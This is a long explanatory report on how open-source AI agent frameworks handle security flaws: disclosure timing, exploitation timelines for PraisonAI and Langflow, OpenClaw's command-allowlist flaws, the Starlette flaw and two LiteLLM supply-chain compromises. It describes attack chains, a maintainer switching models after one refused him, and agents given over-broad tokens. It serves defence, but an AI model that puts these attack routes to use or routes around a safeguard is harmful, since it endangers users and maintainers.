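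It is usually best to publthe fix and the notice together. If the notice comes first, attackers know about the flaw while users can do little except switch the feature off. If the fix comes first, careful users can install it, but attackers can read the changed code and work out what was wrong. Waiting for a CVE ID can delay joint publication. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said that GitHub used to assign an ID in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, according to a post by the developer Simon Willison (2026). Rclone therefore releases its fixes with the ID marked as pending, which is better than holding back a finished fix.

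### Three cases by the clock

PraisonAI, Langflow and Flowise are open-source programs for building AI agents. Attackers targeted a serious flaw in each, but how quickly they did so varied widely. Times are in UTC.

| | PraisonAI | Langflow | Flowise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider could do | Start the owner's agents without logging in | Run code on the server without logging in | Run code on the server |
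| First dated public notice | 8 May 2026 (CVE record) | 16 March 2026 (project's advisory) | September 2025 |
| Entry in GitHub's database | 11 May, 13:56 | 17 March, 20:05 | September 2025 |
| First hostile activity reported | 11 May, 17:40 (a probe) | 18 March, 16:04 (an attack) | April 2026 (confirmed attacks) |
| Delay | 3 hours 44 minutes after GitHub's entry | 19 hours 59 minutes after GitHub's entry | Nearly seven months after the patch |
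| Most useful remedy | A login by default and a faster release | Isolation of outside code and a faster release | Faster installation |

#### PraisonAI

PraisonAI, which coordinates several agents at once, is much smaller than OpenClaw, with about 7,100 GitHub stars. It included an older server program with the login check switched off, so anyone who could reach the server could list the owner's agents and start them. Callers could not give the agents new instructions, because the server ignored their messages and ran whatever task the owner had set up. The harm depended on that task, but at the least, someone could start it repeatedly and leave the owner with a large bill from the model provider.

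The security company Sysdig keeps decoy machines online to see how soon attackers react to new advisories. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) describes an automated scanner that found the missing login and moved on without starting any agents. That was preparation for an attack, so "probed" describes it better than "exploited". GCVE marked the flaw as exploited on 14 May, with 70% confidence in the evidence, and noted that it was not yet in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

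Attackers could have known about the flaw for longer than the figure of under four hours suggests. A copy of the CVE record, OSV's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026), gives its publication date as 8 May, three days before the GitHub entry from which Clark counts. But people who rely on GitHub's alerts still had less than four hours, and according to Clark the newest release available when the entry appeared was vulnerable, so even users who always updated at once were exposed. In an article the next day, Clark told users to install version 4.6.34.

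That version did not end the problem. PraisonAI also has a tool that writes server programs, and until version 4.6.40 those programs had login switched off by default, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47393*. A later advisory, which GitLab reproduces, describes a third way to start agents without a login and calls it a "sibling/incomplete-fix variant" of the earlier flaws. In June a researcher found a fourth in version 4.6.48 (GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026)). The maintainers were fixing each way in separately, and a single check covering all of them would have prevented most of this work.

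#### Langflow

Langflow lets people build agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Owners can make a finished workflow public so that strangers can run it without an account. Because of a flaw, the server also accepted changed workflows from these strangers, including program code, and ran them.

Sysdig set up decoys running vulnerable copies of Langflow within hours of the advisory. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that no demonstration of the attack was public, so the attackers had apparently built their own from the advisory's description. About 25 hours after the advisory, one of them was copying the server's settings, which normally include database passwords and keys to AI accounts. The decoys recorded attacks from six internet addresses in 48 hours, and Sysdig thinks four of these probably belonged to one operator. Sysdig recommends detecting such attacks as they happen and sells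 software that does this, but its log of times and events is detailed enough for other specialists to compare with their own.

Langflow's maintainers seem to have published the notice before users had a fix. A copy of GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) lists "None" under patched versions and shows that the project published its own advisory on 16 March, so attackers may have had about two days. That advisory described the weak point precisely enough to attack. The CVE record, OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), appeared on 20 March and names version 1.9.0 as the fix. A shorter notice telling owners to switch off public workflows would have served them better while they had no fixed version to install.

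CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 26 March, according to CipherWatch's *Langflow RCE CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within 20 Hours, Added to CISA KEV* (2026). The listing obliged US federal agencies to patch the flaw, but it came eight days after the first attack on Sysdig's decoys.

An earlier Langflow flaw, which CISA listed in May 2025, had also let outsiders run code. The developers fixed that one by requiring a login at the affected address. They could not require a login for a feature meant for people without accounts, so they needed to stop accepting code from visitors or run it isolated from the server's keys. The March fix evidently did not do this completely, because OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another way for visitors to run their own code through the same feature. The developers fixed that flaw in version 1.9.2. In late March, CERT-Renater's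 *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN338* (2026) warned French universities about another critical flaw, which let logged-in users run code through Langflow's assistant.

#### Flowise

Flowise released its fix in September 2025. VulnCheck confirmed attacks in April 2026, nearly seven months later, though the attacks may have started earlier without anyone noticing. Still, every copy attackers broke into through this flaw was running a version that its owner could have replaced months before, so a faster fix or a better-written advisory would have done little to help these users.

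Organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, according to Sysdig. Patches for agent builders may take longer, since data science teams often run these tools outside the company's normal update routine. A project can shorten the delay by showing a warning inside the program when a security update is available, and by releasing security fixes separately from new features so that updating is less likely to break anything. Automatic updates are faster still, but they would deliver a malicious release just as quickly.

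### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw has also had repeated flaws, which show why the deeper repair can be worth the trouble. An owner can restrict an agent to a list of approved commands. OpenClaw enforced the list by working out from each command's text which program it would start. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined, 77 (16.4%) concerned this mechanism.

They trace the problem to the assumption that the text is enough to identify the command. The operating system may interpret the same text differently from the check. People can write one command in many ways, and some approved programs can do the work of unapproved ones. A narrow patch lets the check recognise one more form but leaves others for researchers to find. Advisories about this mechanism rose from 46 in a February snapshot to 77 by mid-April.

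OpenClaw's list of permitted settings works because settings have fixed names. Its list of permitted commands failed because OpenClaw could not reliably identify the command it was checking. A safer design starts one named program directly, without having the operating system interpret a line of text, and limits what that program can access. But the agent then loses the ability to combine commands freely, which is much of what makes it useful on a computer.

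Isolation would help even when the check fails, but it has to work by default. Suwansathit and colleagues attributed 39 advisories to OpenClaw's sandbox and found that the framework did not enforce isolation itself, but relied on how the user had configured the underlying container software.

The connectors to chat apps had a similar history, with 119 advisories. OpenClaw had 15 of these connectors, and each separately checked who could give the agent orders. A recurring mistake was to identify people by details they could change on the chat platform, which let someone pose as an authorized user. One shared check based on permanent account numbers would let maintainers fix the mistake in one place.

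Suwansathit and colleagues showed that flaws in OpenClaw, like the two in Browser Use, could be combined. Three of them, each rated moderate or high, formed a complete path from a model's request to control of the host machine.

### How well AI writes the repairs

If maintainers are short of time, AI might write more of the fixes. Ma and colleagues tested this on 116 flaws. These were the 41 they had found that depend on a language model and 75 ordinary programming mistakes, such as unsafe file handling, in software connected with AI.

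The researchers gave five repair agents a description of each flaw but no hint of the solution, and ran each agent with four models. A patch had to stop the original attack and several variations of it without breaking the program's normal functions. The tests replayed fixed examples of hostile output to keep the results repeatable.

Across these 20 combinations, the average success rate on the first attempt was 10.8% lower for flaws that involve a model than for other kinds. The agents did worst on database queries written by a model, actions that an agent takes with its tools, and model output that a program displays unsafely. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the agent repaired no flaws in at least one of these three categories. The categories contain only seven, seven and four flaws, so this result is less serious than it sounds.

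On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. For example, a patch that blocks every database query from a model stops the attack but also removes the feature. A patch that looks for one suspicious phrase keeps the feature but lets a reworded attack through. Reviewers of an AI-written fix therefore need tests for both security and function, and a project with few tests will gain less from AI repairs. The models in the study included GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer ones probably do better. But replaying attacks may have made the task easier than it is in practice, where an attacker can change the wording after reading the patch.

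### Whether embargoes still work

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argued in August 2026 that keeping a flaw secret no longer gives maintainers time to prepare a fix. Coordinated disclosure relies on secrecy to provide that time.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a private report of a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, that could let a visitor reach files outside a website's shared folder. Madhavapeddy opened a public pull request with the fix for others to review, and about ten minutes later his own website was receiving probes for this kind of flaw. He had also asked an AI agent to examine the code, telling it only roughly what to look for. The agent found several related problems and produced a working attack in under a minute.

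The public pull request had already ended the secrecy, so the probes are weak evidence against embargoes. They are better evidence against reviewing security fixes in public, which maintainers can avoid by using GitHub's private copies of a repository. Web servers also receive such probes all the time, so showing how many the pull request caused would require a count from the days before it.

The experiment with the agent is harder to dismiss. If a hint about the kind of flaw is enough for an agent to find it, a question on a mailing list or a remark in a chat channel could end an embargo without anyone revealing the details. Madhavapeddy knew which library to search and that a flaw existed, which saved the agent a lot of work. He cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their descriptions and only one (7%)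 when it did not. Keeping the description secret therefore still protected users well in 2024. Agents have improved greatly since, and Madhavapeddy's test suggests that they now need much less of the description.

Madhavapeddy also cites an average time to exploitation of minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. In 2018–19, they began about 63 days after it. When attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy only keeps users from protecting themselves. But the average includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it omits cases where an embargo worked and nobody attacked before or after the fix.

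Willison agreed that existing embargo practices appear incompatible with this speed, and the security writer Bruce Schneier shared the argument more widely. According to a reader's comment below Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Madhavapeddy proposed private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", which blocks an attack on a running system before its owner updates the software.

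Developing a fix in private hides it until release, but fewer people review it. The secrecy is also incomplete, because a project that suddenly rewrites one obscure file shows observers where to look. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, compares the problem to wartime codebreaking, when the Allies left some intelligence unused because acting on it would have revealed to the Germans that their code was broken. The same essay includes its author's earlier view that AI had given defenders the edge, since it also helps maintainers understand reports and write patches faster.

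Continuous releases work well for a browser maker such as Google, which can send small updates straight to its users. But library maintainers, Madhavapeddy points out, don't control the machines where people use their code. Virtual patching is meant for those machines. In November OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source tool that uses AI-generated shields to block attacks on Linux systems without interrupting service (The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026)). A tool like this could plausibly have helped Langflow users in the days without a fix. It is less likely to stop a manipulated agent that does harm through functions it is allowed to use, because this looks like normal work to the operating system.

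Long embargoes are the hardest to defend. Wiz reported serious flaws in the programming language PHP to PHP's security team on 24 August 2026, and the fix and public notice were planned for 21 October, 58 days later, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. PHP took 28 days to acknowledge the report. Wiz had found the first flaw with the help of models from Google and OpenAI, so others with similar tools could have found it during those weeks.

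A short embargo still makes sense for agent software. It does little harm if the maintainers start work at once, and it prevents what happened to Langflow's users, when attackers had a description of the flaw and users had no fix. Maintainers should expect the flaw to stay secret for only a few days and release the fix as soon as it passes its tests. They should also be ready to publish early if someone else finds the same flaw or attacks begin.

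### More flaws found than fixed

Faster releases are difficult when security reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. Willison reports that Rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Craig-Wood estimated that about three-quarters contained something that needed attention, which is roughly 30 reports in that month.

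Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* says the project has the selected users of the Mythos model scan important software for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of the results in November 2026 and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix.

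The true share is probably higher, because maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger does not yet mark as fixed, some reports may have been recent, and others may turn out to be duplicates or mistakes. VulnCheck was also critical of the project. But even if the number of fixes were five times as high, nearly four-fifths of the flaws would remain unfixed. The ledger covers many kinds of software and gives no separate rate for agent frameworks. GitHub and Microsoft's much smaller pilot, which gave maintainers checked fixes, did better, but most of its repairs were still unreleased in mid-November.

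Access to the strongest models is uneven too. When Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable to examine the affected code in his own library, its safeguards blocked the request because he was not part of Glasswing, so he turned to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Limits meant to slow attackers can therefore slow a volunteer maintainer, while attackers use any model that allows the request. Better access would help maintainers find flaws and draft fixes, but Madhavapeddy notes that writing a security patch without breaking anything else is more work than writing an attack.

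### Measures an outsider can compute

Four measures separate a project that fixes slowly from one whose users update slowly.

| Measure | How to compute it | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Date of the first release with the fix, minus the date of the private report | Finders' published timelines and the package registry's release dates | The date when a maintainer merged the fix may be weeks before the release |
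| Time to install | Days from that release until half of the copies observed are running a fixed version | Repeated internet scans that read version numbers | Scans miss copies on private networks |
| Share on a fixed version | Copies running a fixed version, divided by all copies with a known version | One such scan, or download counts by version | Automated systems can download a package many times without anyone using it |
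| Repeat flaws | Advisories with the same cause as an earlier one, divided by all advisories in the period | Advisory texts and their CWE categories | Broad categories can group unrelated mistakes |

If a scan finds 800 copies of a framework with a visible version number and 520 have the fix, the share on a fixed version is 65%. If that share was 40% a week after the fix was released and 55% after two weeks, the median time to install was between one and two weeks.

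When the date of the private report hasn't been published, an outsider can still measure the time between the public notice and the first fixed release. The fixed release should come out no later than the notice. If it comes out later, attackers can read about the flaw before users can install a fix, which GitHub's page suggests happened with Langflow in March.

Repeat flaws take more judgement to identify. The CVE record for PraisonAI's first flaw and the advisory from June both have the CWE category for missing authentication, and their descriptions confirm that the mistake is the same. OpenClaw has 77 advisories about approved commands, and the 76 after the first make up about 16% of the 470. A high share of repeats suggests that maintainers should spend their next free week on the design before they patch another case.

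An average repair time that counts only fixed flaws can make a project look faster than it is if it repairs easy problems quickly and leaves hard ones open. A fair comparison also lists every known flaw that is still open and how many days ago it was reported.

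## Controlling dependencies, contributors and releases

Maintainers can fix every flaw in their own code and still ship flaws from their dependencies. A dependency may contain an honest mistake, which every project using the package inherits until it adopts the fix. An attacker may also take over a package, or an account that can publish it, and release a malicious version under a trusted name. Users should install the fix for an honest mistake quickly, but a malicious release does most of its harm to people who install new versions quickly, and users can't tell from the version number which kind of release they are getting.

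### The software under a browser agent

The agent that booked the flight to Lisbon needs several layers of software, and different people maintain each one.

| Layer | Example | Who patches it | What can hold up a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | web-ui, or a company's own product | Its developers | They must adopt new versions of everything below and release again |
| Browser tool | Browser Use | The company's employees | Testing with new versions of the gateway and the automation library |
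| Model gateway | LiteLLM | The company's employees | Testing with many model providers |
| Web library | Starlette | Volunteers | Lack of free time |
| Automation library | Playwright | Microsoft | Testing with each new browser version |
| Browser | Chromium | Google and other contributors | Agents often run a separate copy that doesn't update itself |

The layers form two branches. A browser tool can reach language models through a gateway, and it reaches web pages through an automation library and a browser. LiteLLM, one such gateway, uses Starlette to handle requests.

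Delays add up when each project accepts only one exact version of the package it depends on. Suppose Starlette's developers release a fix, and the gateway, the browser tool and the application each in turn need a week to test it and publish a new version. The user then waits three weeks for the fix. If every project accepts any newer version, the user can get the fix the same day by reinstalling, but could also get a malicious release just as quickly.

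An ordinary copy of Chrome updates itself, but Playwright normally installs a specific Chromium build for each Playwright release. A browser fix may therefore not reach the agent until someone updates Playwright.

An upper layer can also switch off the protections of a lower one. When Amiet examined web-ui in 2025, it started Chromium by default without the protections that stop one website from reading or controlling another. A hostile page that the agent visited could then operate web-ui's control page on the same machine. This exposed even private copies to the flaw in Amiet's unanswered report, and updating Chromium would not have helped unless the setting was also changed.

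### The flaw in Starlette

In late May 2026, news reports warned that a critical vulnerability in Starlette, a Python library for building web services, had left millions of AI agents open to attack (Ars Technica, *Millions of AI agents imperiled by critical vulnerability in open source package*, 2026). Starlette's developer says it is downloaded 325 million times a week. FastAPI, a popular web framework, is built on it, as are LiteLLM, many MCP servers and vLLM, a program for running language models.

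The flaw was accidental. Starlette used the address in a visitor's request to choose which function to run. It also rebuilt the full address for the application to use, partly from unchecked information that the visitor controlled. Some applications used the rebuilt address to decide whether a visitor had to log in. A visitor could make such an application check a harmless address while Starlette ran a protected function. The security company X41 D-Sec found this weakness in several popular projects, and in some of them it let an outsider run code on the server.

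According to X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026), the company found the flaw on 27 January and reported it on 4 February. The maintainers replied the next day and proposed a patch on 1 March. They released the fix in version 1.0.1 on 21 May, 106 days after the report and 81 days after proposing the patch.

In *CVE-2026-48710*, Starlette's maintainer, Trylesinski, writes that everyone on the project's side had a full-time job and maintained the software in their free time. X41 D-Sec first asked for publication within about a month and offered a call within days, a pace Trylesinski thought suited a company with security staff on call. The firm dropped the deadline after the maintainers objected. Near the end, it suggested publishing the advisory before the patch, and Trylesinski was right to resist, given what happened to Langflow's users. X41 D-Sec's impatience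 is still understandable, since a patch had existed for weeks and others could have found the same mistake.

Trylesinski also argues that the fault lay with applications that based login checks on an address, which is fragile for other reasons too. X41 D-Sec answers that developers would not expect the address Starlette gave them to differ from the one a visitor requested. That expectation seems reasonable, and Starlette was the best place for the fix either way. *BADHOST* (2026), a notice from OSTIF, the non-profit that managed the audit that found the flaw, calls this a "responsibility gap" because thousands of projects would each have needed their own fix if the maintainer had refused.

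The severity score gave those projects little warning. INCIBE's copy of the official record, *CVE-2026-48710*, lists 6.5, or "medium", and OSTIF considers the project's own rating far too low for the software built on Starlette. X41 D-Sec, using a newer version of CVSS, rated the harm to Starlette itself as none and the harm to the systems behind it as high. A library's score can't reflect what every application does with the library, so an agent framework's maintainers have to work out the severity for their own users.

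The "millions" figure came from a researcher's warning rather than a count of vulnerable agents. Automated systems download the same package many times, and an agent was at risk only if its software checked logins in the fragile way and no server in front of it rejected malformed requests. But attackers did use the flaw. On 2 September, 104 days after the fix came out, CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, as Forkast and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported. The same batch included a flaw in LiteLLM that let outsiders open an MCP session without valid credentials.

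OSTIF published its longer notice because users were slow to install the new version. Many AI programs come as container images, which include their own copies of the packages they need. Updating Starlette on the host machine doesn't update the copy inside an image, so somebody has to rebuild and redeploy each image.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM came through Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March, attackers changed version labels in one of Trivy's GitHub repositories to point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

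In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three causes of the attack on LiteLLM. The build system did not hold the Trivy scanner to a fixed version, every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. As far as the company can tell, the malicious scanner read those credentials when it ran. Dholakia and Jaff are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, so they had reason to make the attack sound sophisticated, but their account is frank about the company's own mistakes.

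The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, the Python package registry, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither had a matching release on GitHub. Both contained malware that searched a machine for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when someone loaded LiteLLM's gateway server, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM after installing it.

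The AI company FutureSearch found the malware by luck. One of its engineers was using an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor, and the plugin pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malware made it keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed, and the engineer traced the cause with Anthropic's Claude Code. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company alerted PyPI and emailed LiteLLM's maintainers. Someone using the owner's account then closed the public GitHub issue about the malware, while hundreds of automated accounts filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that attackers very likely controlled the maintainers' accounts.

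After 13 reports from users, PyPI's staff quarantined the package, which prevented further installations. By 16:00, they and LiteLLM's developers had deleted both versions. The crash had made the theft visible, and better-written malware could have gone unnoticed for longer.

#### How long it lasted and whom it reached

Accounts of the attack's length differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were live for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and says the first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible because its staff imposed the quarantine. It also fits the timeline in *When security scanners become the weapon*, by the security company Integrity360, in which FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48. FutureSearch's figure would put the quarantine at 11:25, before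 that discovery.

The longer period also explains much of the gap between the download counts. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,020 a minute. PyPI counts more than 119,000 over the whole period, or about 780 a minute. One automated build system can download a package hundreds of times a day, so neither figure is a count of victims. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time had no version restriction and fetched the newest version.

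FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency.

| What the package accepted | Packages | Open to the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A range that stopped earlier | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

2,054 packages (88%) would have let an installer choose a malicious version. The count excludes packages that depended on LiteLLM indirectly, as many agent tools do. An open version range put people at risk only if they installed the package during the hours when the malicious versions were available. It would also have let them get a fix promptly if LiteLLM had had an accidental flaw, so the 88% isn't a measure of carelessness.

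### MCP servers that change under the same name

An attacker who takes over a PyPI package has to publish a new version, which leaves a record, but an MCP server running on somebody else's computer can change without leaving one. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers in the public MCP registry changed what they advertised, covering all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026.

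Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared consecutive versions on the three things the registry records: the server's description, the packages it installs and the internet address it uses. At least one of these had changed in 51.1% of the servers. In 40.6%, the change was "silent", meaning that the names stayed the same while the description or destination changed. And 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registry name, a change the protocol does not report to users who have already installed them.

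Most of these changes may be harmless, since developers rewrite descriptions to make them clearer and move to cheaper hosting. But a user who approved a server in June may be sending data to a different machine in August, with no easy way to notice. The registry also doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so the study may understate the most important changes. It could not detect, for example, whether a tool for reading appointments could now delete them.

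Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers. Those with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious warning, while popular servers had only somewhat lower odds than obscure ones. When Kraishan checked a sample of 294 warnings by hand, only 56% were correct. Adjusting for such errors lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The link with silent changes is useful for deciding which servers to inspect first, but it doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses.

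#### Abandoned servers

A server that never changes can also be a problem. More than a fifth of the valid servers that Guo and colleagues studied had been inactive for over a year. Kraishan found stronger signs of neglect in the official registry, where 2,548 servers, about one in seven of those with a usable GitHub link, pointed to repositories that no longer existed or were no longer public. Users may still be able to install such a server from a package registry, but they can't read its current source or report a flaw on GitHub, and nobody will fix the flaw unless a maintainer of last resort steps in.

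An abandoned server removed from one catalogue may still be listed in others. Guo and colleagues found that 41.9% of projects appeared in more than one of the six catalogues they studied, and only 6.9% in four or more. Catalogue operators who withdraw a dangerous server therefore need to tell the other operators, and users can't treat a server's absence from one catalogue as a warning.

### Gaming contributor trust

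Attackers can also try to earn a maintainer's access instead of stealing it. In the best-known case, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the compression tool XZ Utils for about two years, became a co-maintainer and hid a back door in releases in 2024. Maintainers of large projects can't know everyone who sends them code, so they rely on signs of reliability. OpenClaw's maintainers found that people had learned to fake these signs.

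Some people copied pull requests to collect the project's badges for accepted work, so maintainers had to work out which version was the original. Steinberger also told GitHub that a company had used an automated pull request to advertise its product. Josh Lehman, another maintainer, said some contributors had several hundred pull requests open at once, produced by automated systems that searched the project for anything to change.

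These maintainers describe people seeking credibility and publicity, not trying to plant malicious code, but the same methods would work for an attacker. Building a long record of small, correct changes used to take months, which discouraged most people with bad intentions, but an AI agent can now do it in days.

OpenClaw's maintainers have started to look for evidence that contributors thought about their changes. Steinberger asks contributors for the transcript of their conversation with the AI agent and screenshots showing that they tested the change. This makes a change easier to review, but an AI model can also write a convincing transcript. A test that maintainers can run themselves is harder to fake, and it provides more evidence about the code than about the contributor.

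Other projects are writing rules for AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) analysed 281 such policies, mostly from popular GitHub projects. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code and 14.9% prohibited it. About two-thirds required a person to be closely involved, for example by reviewing and understanding the change, and 43.4% made the human contributor accountable for it. Among the 188 countermeasures against poor AI submissions, the most common were closing pull requests quickly (48.4%), banning users (20.8%) and prohibiting fully autonomous agents (13.8%).

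Such policies reduce the number of bad submissions but do little against a patient attacker, who will disclose the use of AI and accept responsibility under a false name. It is safer not to give contributors more power because of their reputation. A contributor with 500 accepted changes can get faster replies, but their next change should still need a review, and they should be able to publish releases only if the project knows who they are.

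### Choosing which versions to install

The simplest protection against a malicious release is to pin a dependency to one exact version. A lock file does this for every package in an application and records a checksum, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. LiteLLM's official container image was safe in March because its build used pinned packages. Pinning only to a version label is weaker because an attacker can sometimes move the label, as happened with Trivy. PyPI therefore recommends identifying build tools by the fingerprint of an exact commit.

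Pinning can delay fixes for accidental flaws. An application pinned to an old, vulnerable version of Starlette stays vulnerable until somebody changes the pin, which a small project may not do for months. Lock files protect only the project that uses them. FutureSearch points out that a library's developers can have a perfect lock file while everyone who installs the library still gets the newest LiteLLM.

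A waiting period is a good compromise. The installer ignores any release younger than, say, three days, which gives researchers and registry staff time to find malware. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious March versions of LiteLLM, which were available for less than three hours. But a three-day wait would also have delayed a Langflow fix when attackers needed only 20 hours to exploit the flaw. PyPI notes that the update services Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. This works only if the project has published an advisory that the service recognises, so maintainers have another reason not to fix flaws silently.

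If everyone waited to install new packages, fewer people would discover malware by accident, as FutureSearch did. Waiting is still worthwhile because security companies scan new packages without installing them on machines that hold passwords. But subtle malware could go undetected for three days if no user installs it, so waiting works best alongside scanning.

A software bill of materials lists every package and version inside a program. It prevents neither kind of trouble, but it can shorten the response from days to minutes. After the Starlette disclosure, a company with a list for each container image could have searched the lists for the affected versions instead of opening every image. Developers have to generate a new list with every build, or it soon becomes misleading. The list shows that a package is present, but not whether the application uses it dangerously, and it can't describe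 an MCP server that runs on someone else's machine.

### Protecting the release

With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, maintainers can publish packages without storing a permanent password. They register the repository and the automated workflow that may release a package, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived credential when it runs. Someone who steals the build system's stored secrets therefore won't find a permanent PyPI password. The project has to build its releases on one of a few supported services, such as GitHub or GitLab, and anyone who controls its account there can still publish.

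Trusted Publishing would have made the March attack harder. FutureSearch writes that it would have prevented the attack, but a malicious scanner that shares an environment with the publishing step might still be able to misuse a temporary credential. After the attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing and planned separate environments for tests, scans and releases. It also began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from.

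#### The second LiteLLM compromise

These measures did not stop the next attack. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that the company had accidentally made public on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code changes. Staff quickly noticed the mistake and removed the file, but never revoked the key.

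On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the system. The agents there accessed GitHub with a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, although they only needed to propose changes. The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens as well.

A LiteLLM release normally needed one engineer to start it and an account tied to a physical device in the office to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish a release, because it wanted to release more often and copy more fixes into older versions. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and a second engineer's to approve it. Two-person approval protects users only if an attacker can't obtain both identities in the same way. The original rule met that condition because the approving account was tied to the physical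 device.

Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway. But removing it would have left more traces in the logs, which the attacker seems to have wanted to avoid. The owner's account is the weak point in most such arrangements. A project should use it rarely, protect it with a hardware key and never give its token to an agent. An agent that proposes changes needs its own account with permission to do only that.

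The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM's staff noticed it shortly before 13:00. The copy on PyPI was frozen by 13:23, but the container images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to them. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

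The rule was relaxed because users need security fixes quickly and a second approver slows every release. A project that expects to publish more often should add approvers with separate devices, which takes some money and planning, rather than relax the rule during its busiest weeks.

### Limiting the damage

Attackers can't compromise a project through a dependency it has removed. Koc said that recent supply-chain attacks had led OpenClaw to examine its dependencies closely, cut the number of core ones and get to know the maintainers of the rest. A browser tool that usually works with one company's models could make LiteLLM an optional extra, so that most users never install it. But a project that replaced Starlette with its own web code would probably make worse mistakes, and outside auditors would be unlikely to find them.

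Isolation limits the damage when something goes wrong. If an agent runs in a container or on a separate machine with only the passwords it needs for the current task, malware has little to steal. These restrictions make agents less convenient to use, and OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that tighter limits on what agents could reach brought complaints. A gateway is hard to isolate from valuable secrets because its purpose is to hold the keys to model accounts, but spending limits and keys that expire can still reduce the loss.

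The controls would have helped to different degrees in the four cases.

| Control | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Starlette | A remote MCP server that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with checksums | Yes, for users and for LiteLLM's scanner | Yes, for users | No, they delay the fix | No, the code runs elsewhere |
| Three-day waiting period | Yes | Yes | No, unless security fixes are exempt | No |
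| Publishing without stored passwords | Probably, with separate build environments | No, the attacker used the real release system | No | No |
| Two-person release | No, the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI | Perhaps, with the physical device | No | No |
| Fewer dependencies | Yes, for projects that could do without LiteLLM | Yes, for the same projects | Rarely practical | Yes, if the user connects fewer servers |
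| Ingredient list | Faster clean-up | Faster clean-up | Faster patching | Little help |
| Isolation | Less to steal | Less to steal | Less harm, and a front server could block the attack | Less data to expose |

Remote MCP servers need a control that most package tools don't provide. The program that connects to a server could save the server's address and tool definitions when the user approves it, and request approval again if either changes. Kraishan recommends this kind of pinning. Frequent prompts would train users to click "yes", so the program should skip the prompt for spelling corrections and show it for a new host or a tool with new powers. Even then, the code behind a server could change while its address and tool definitions stay the same, and a user can't detect that from outside.

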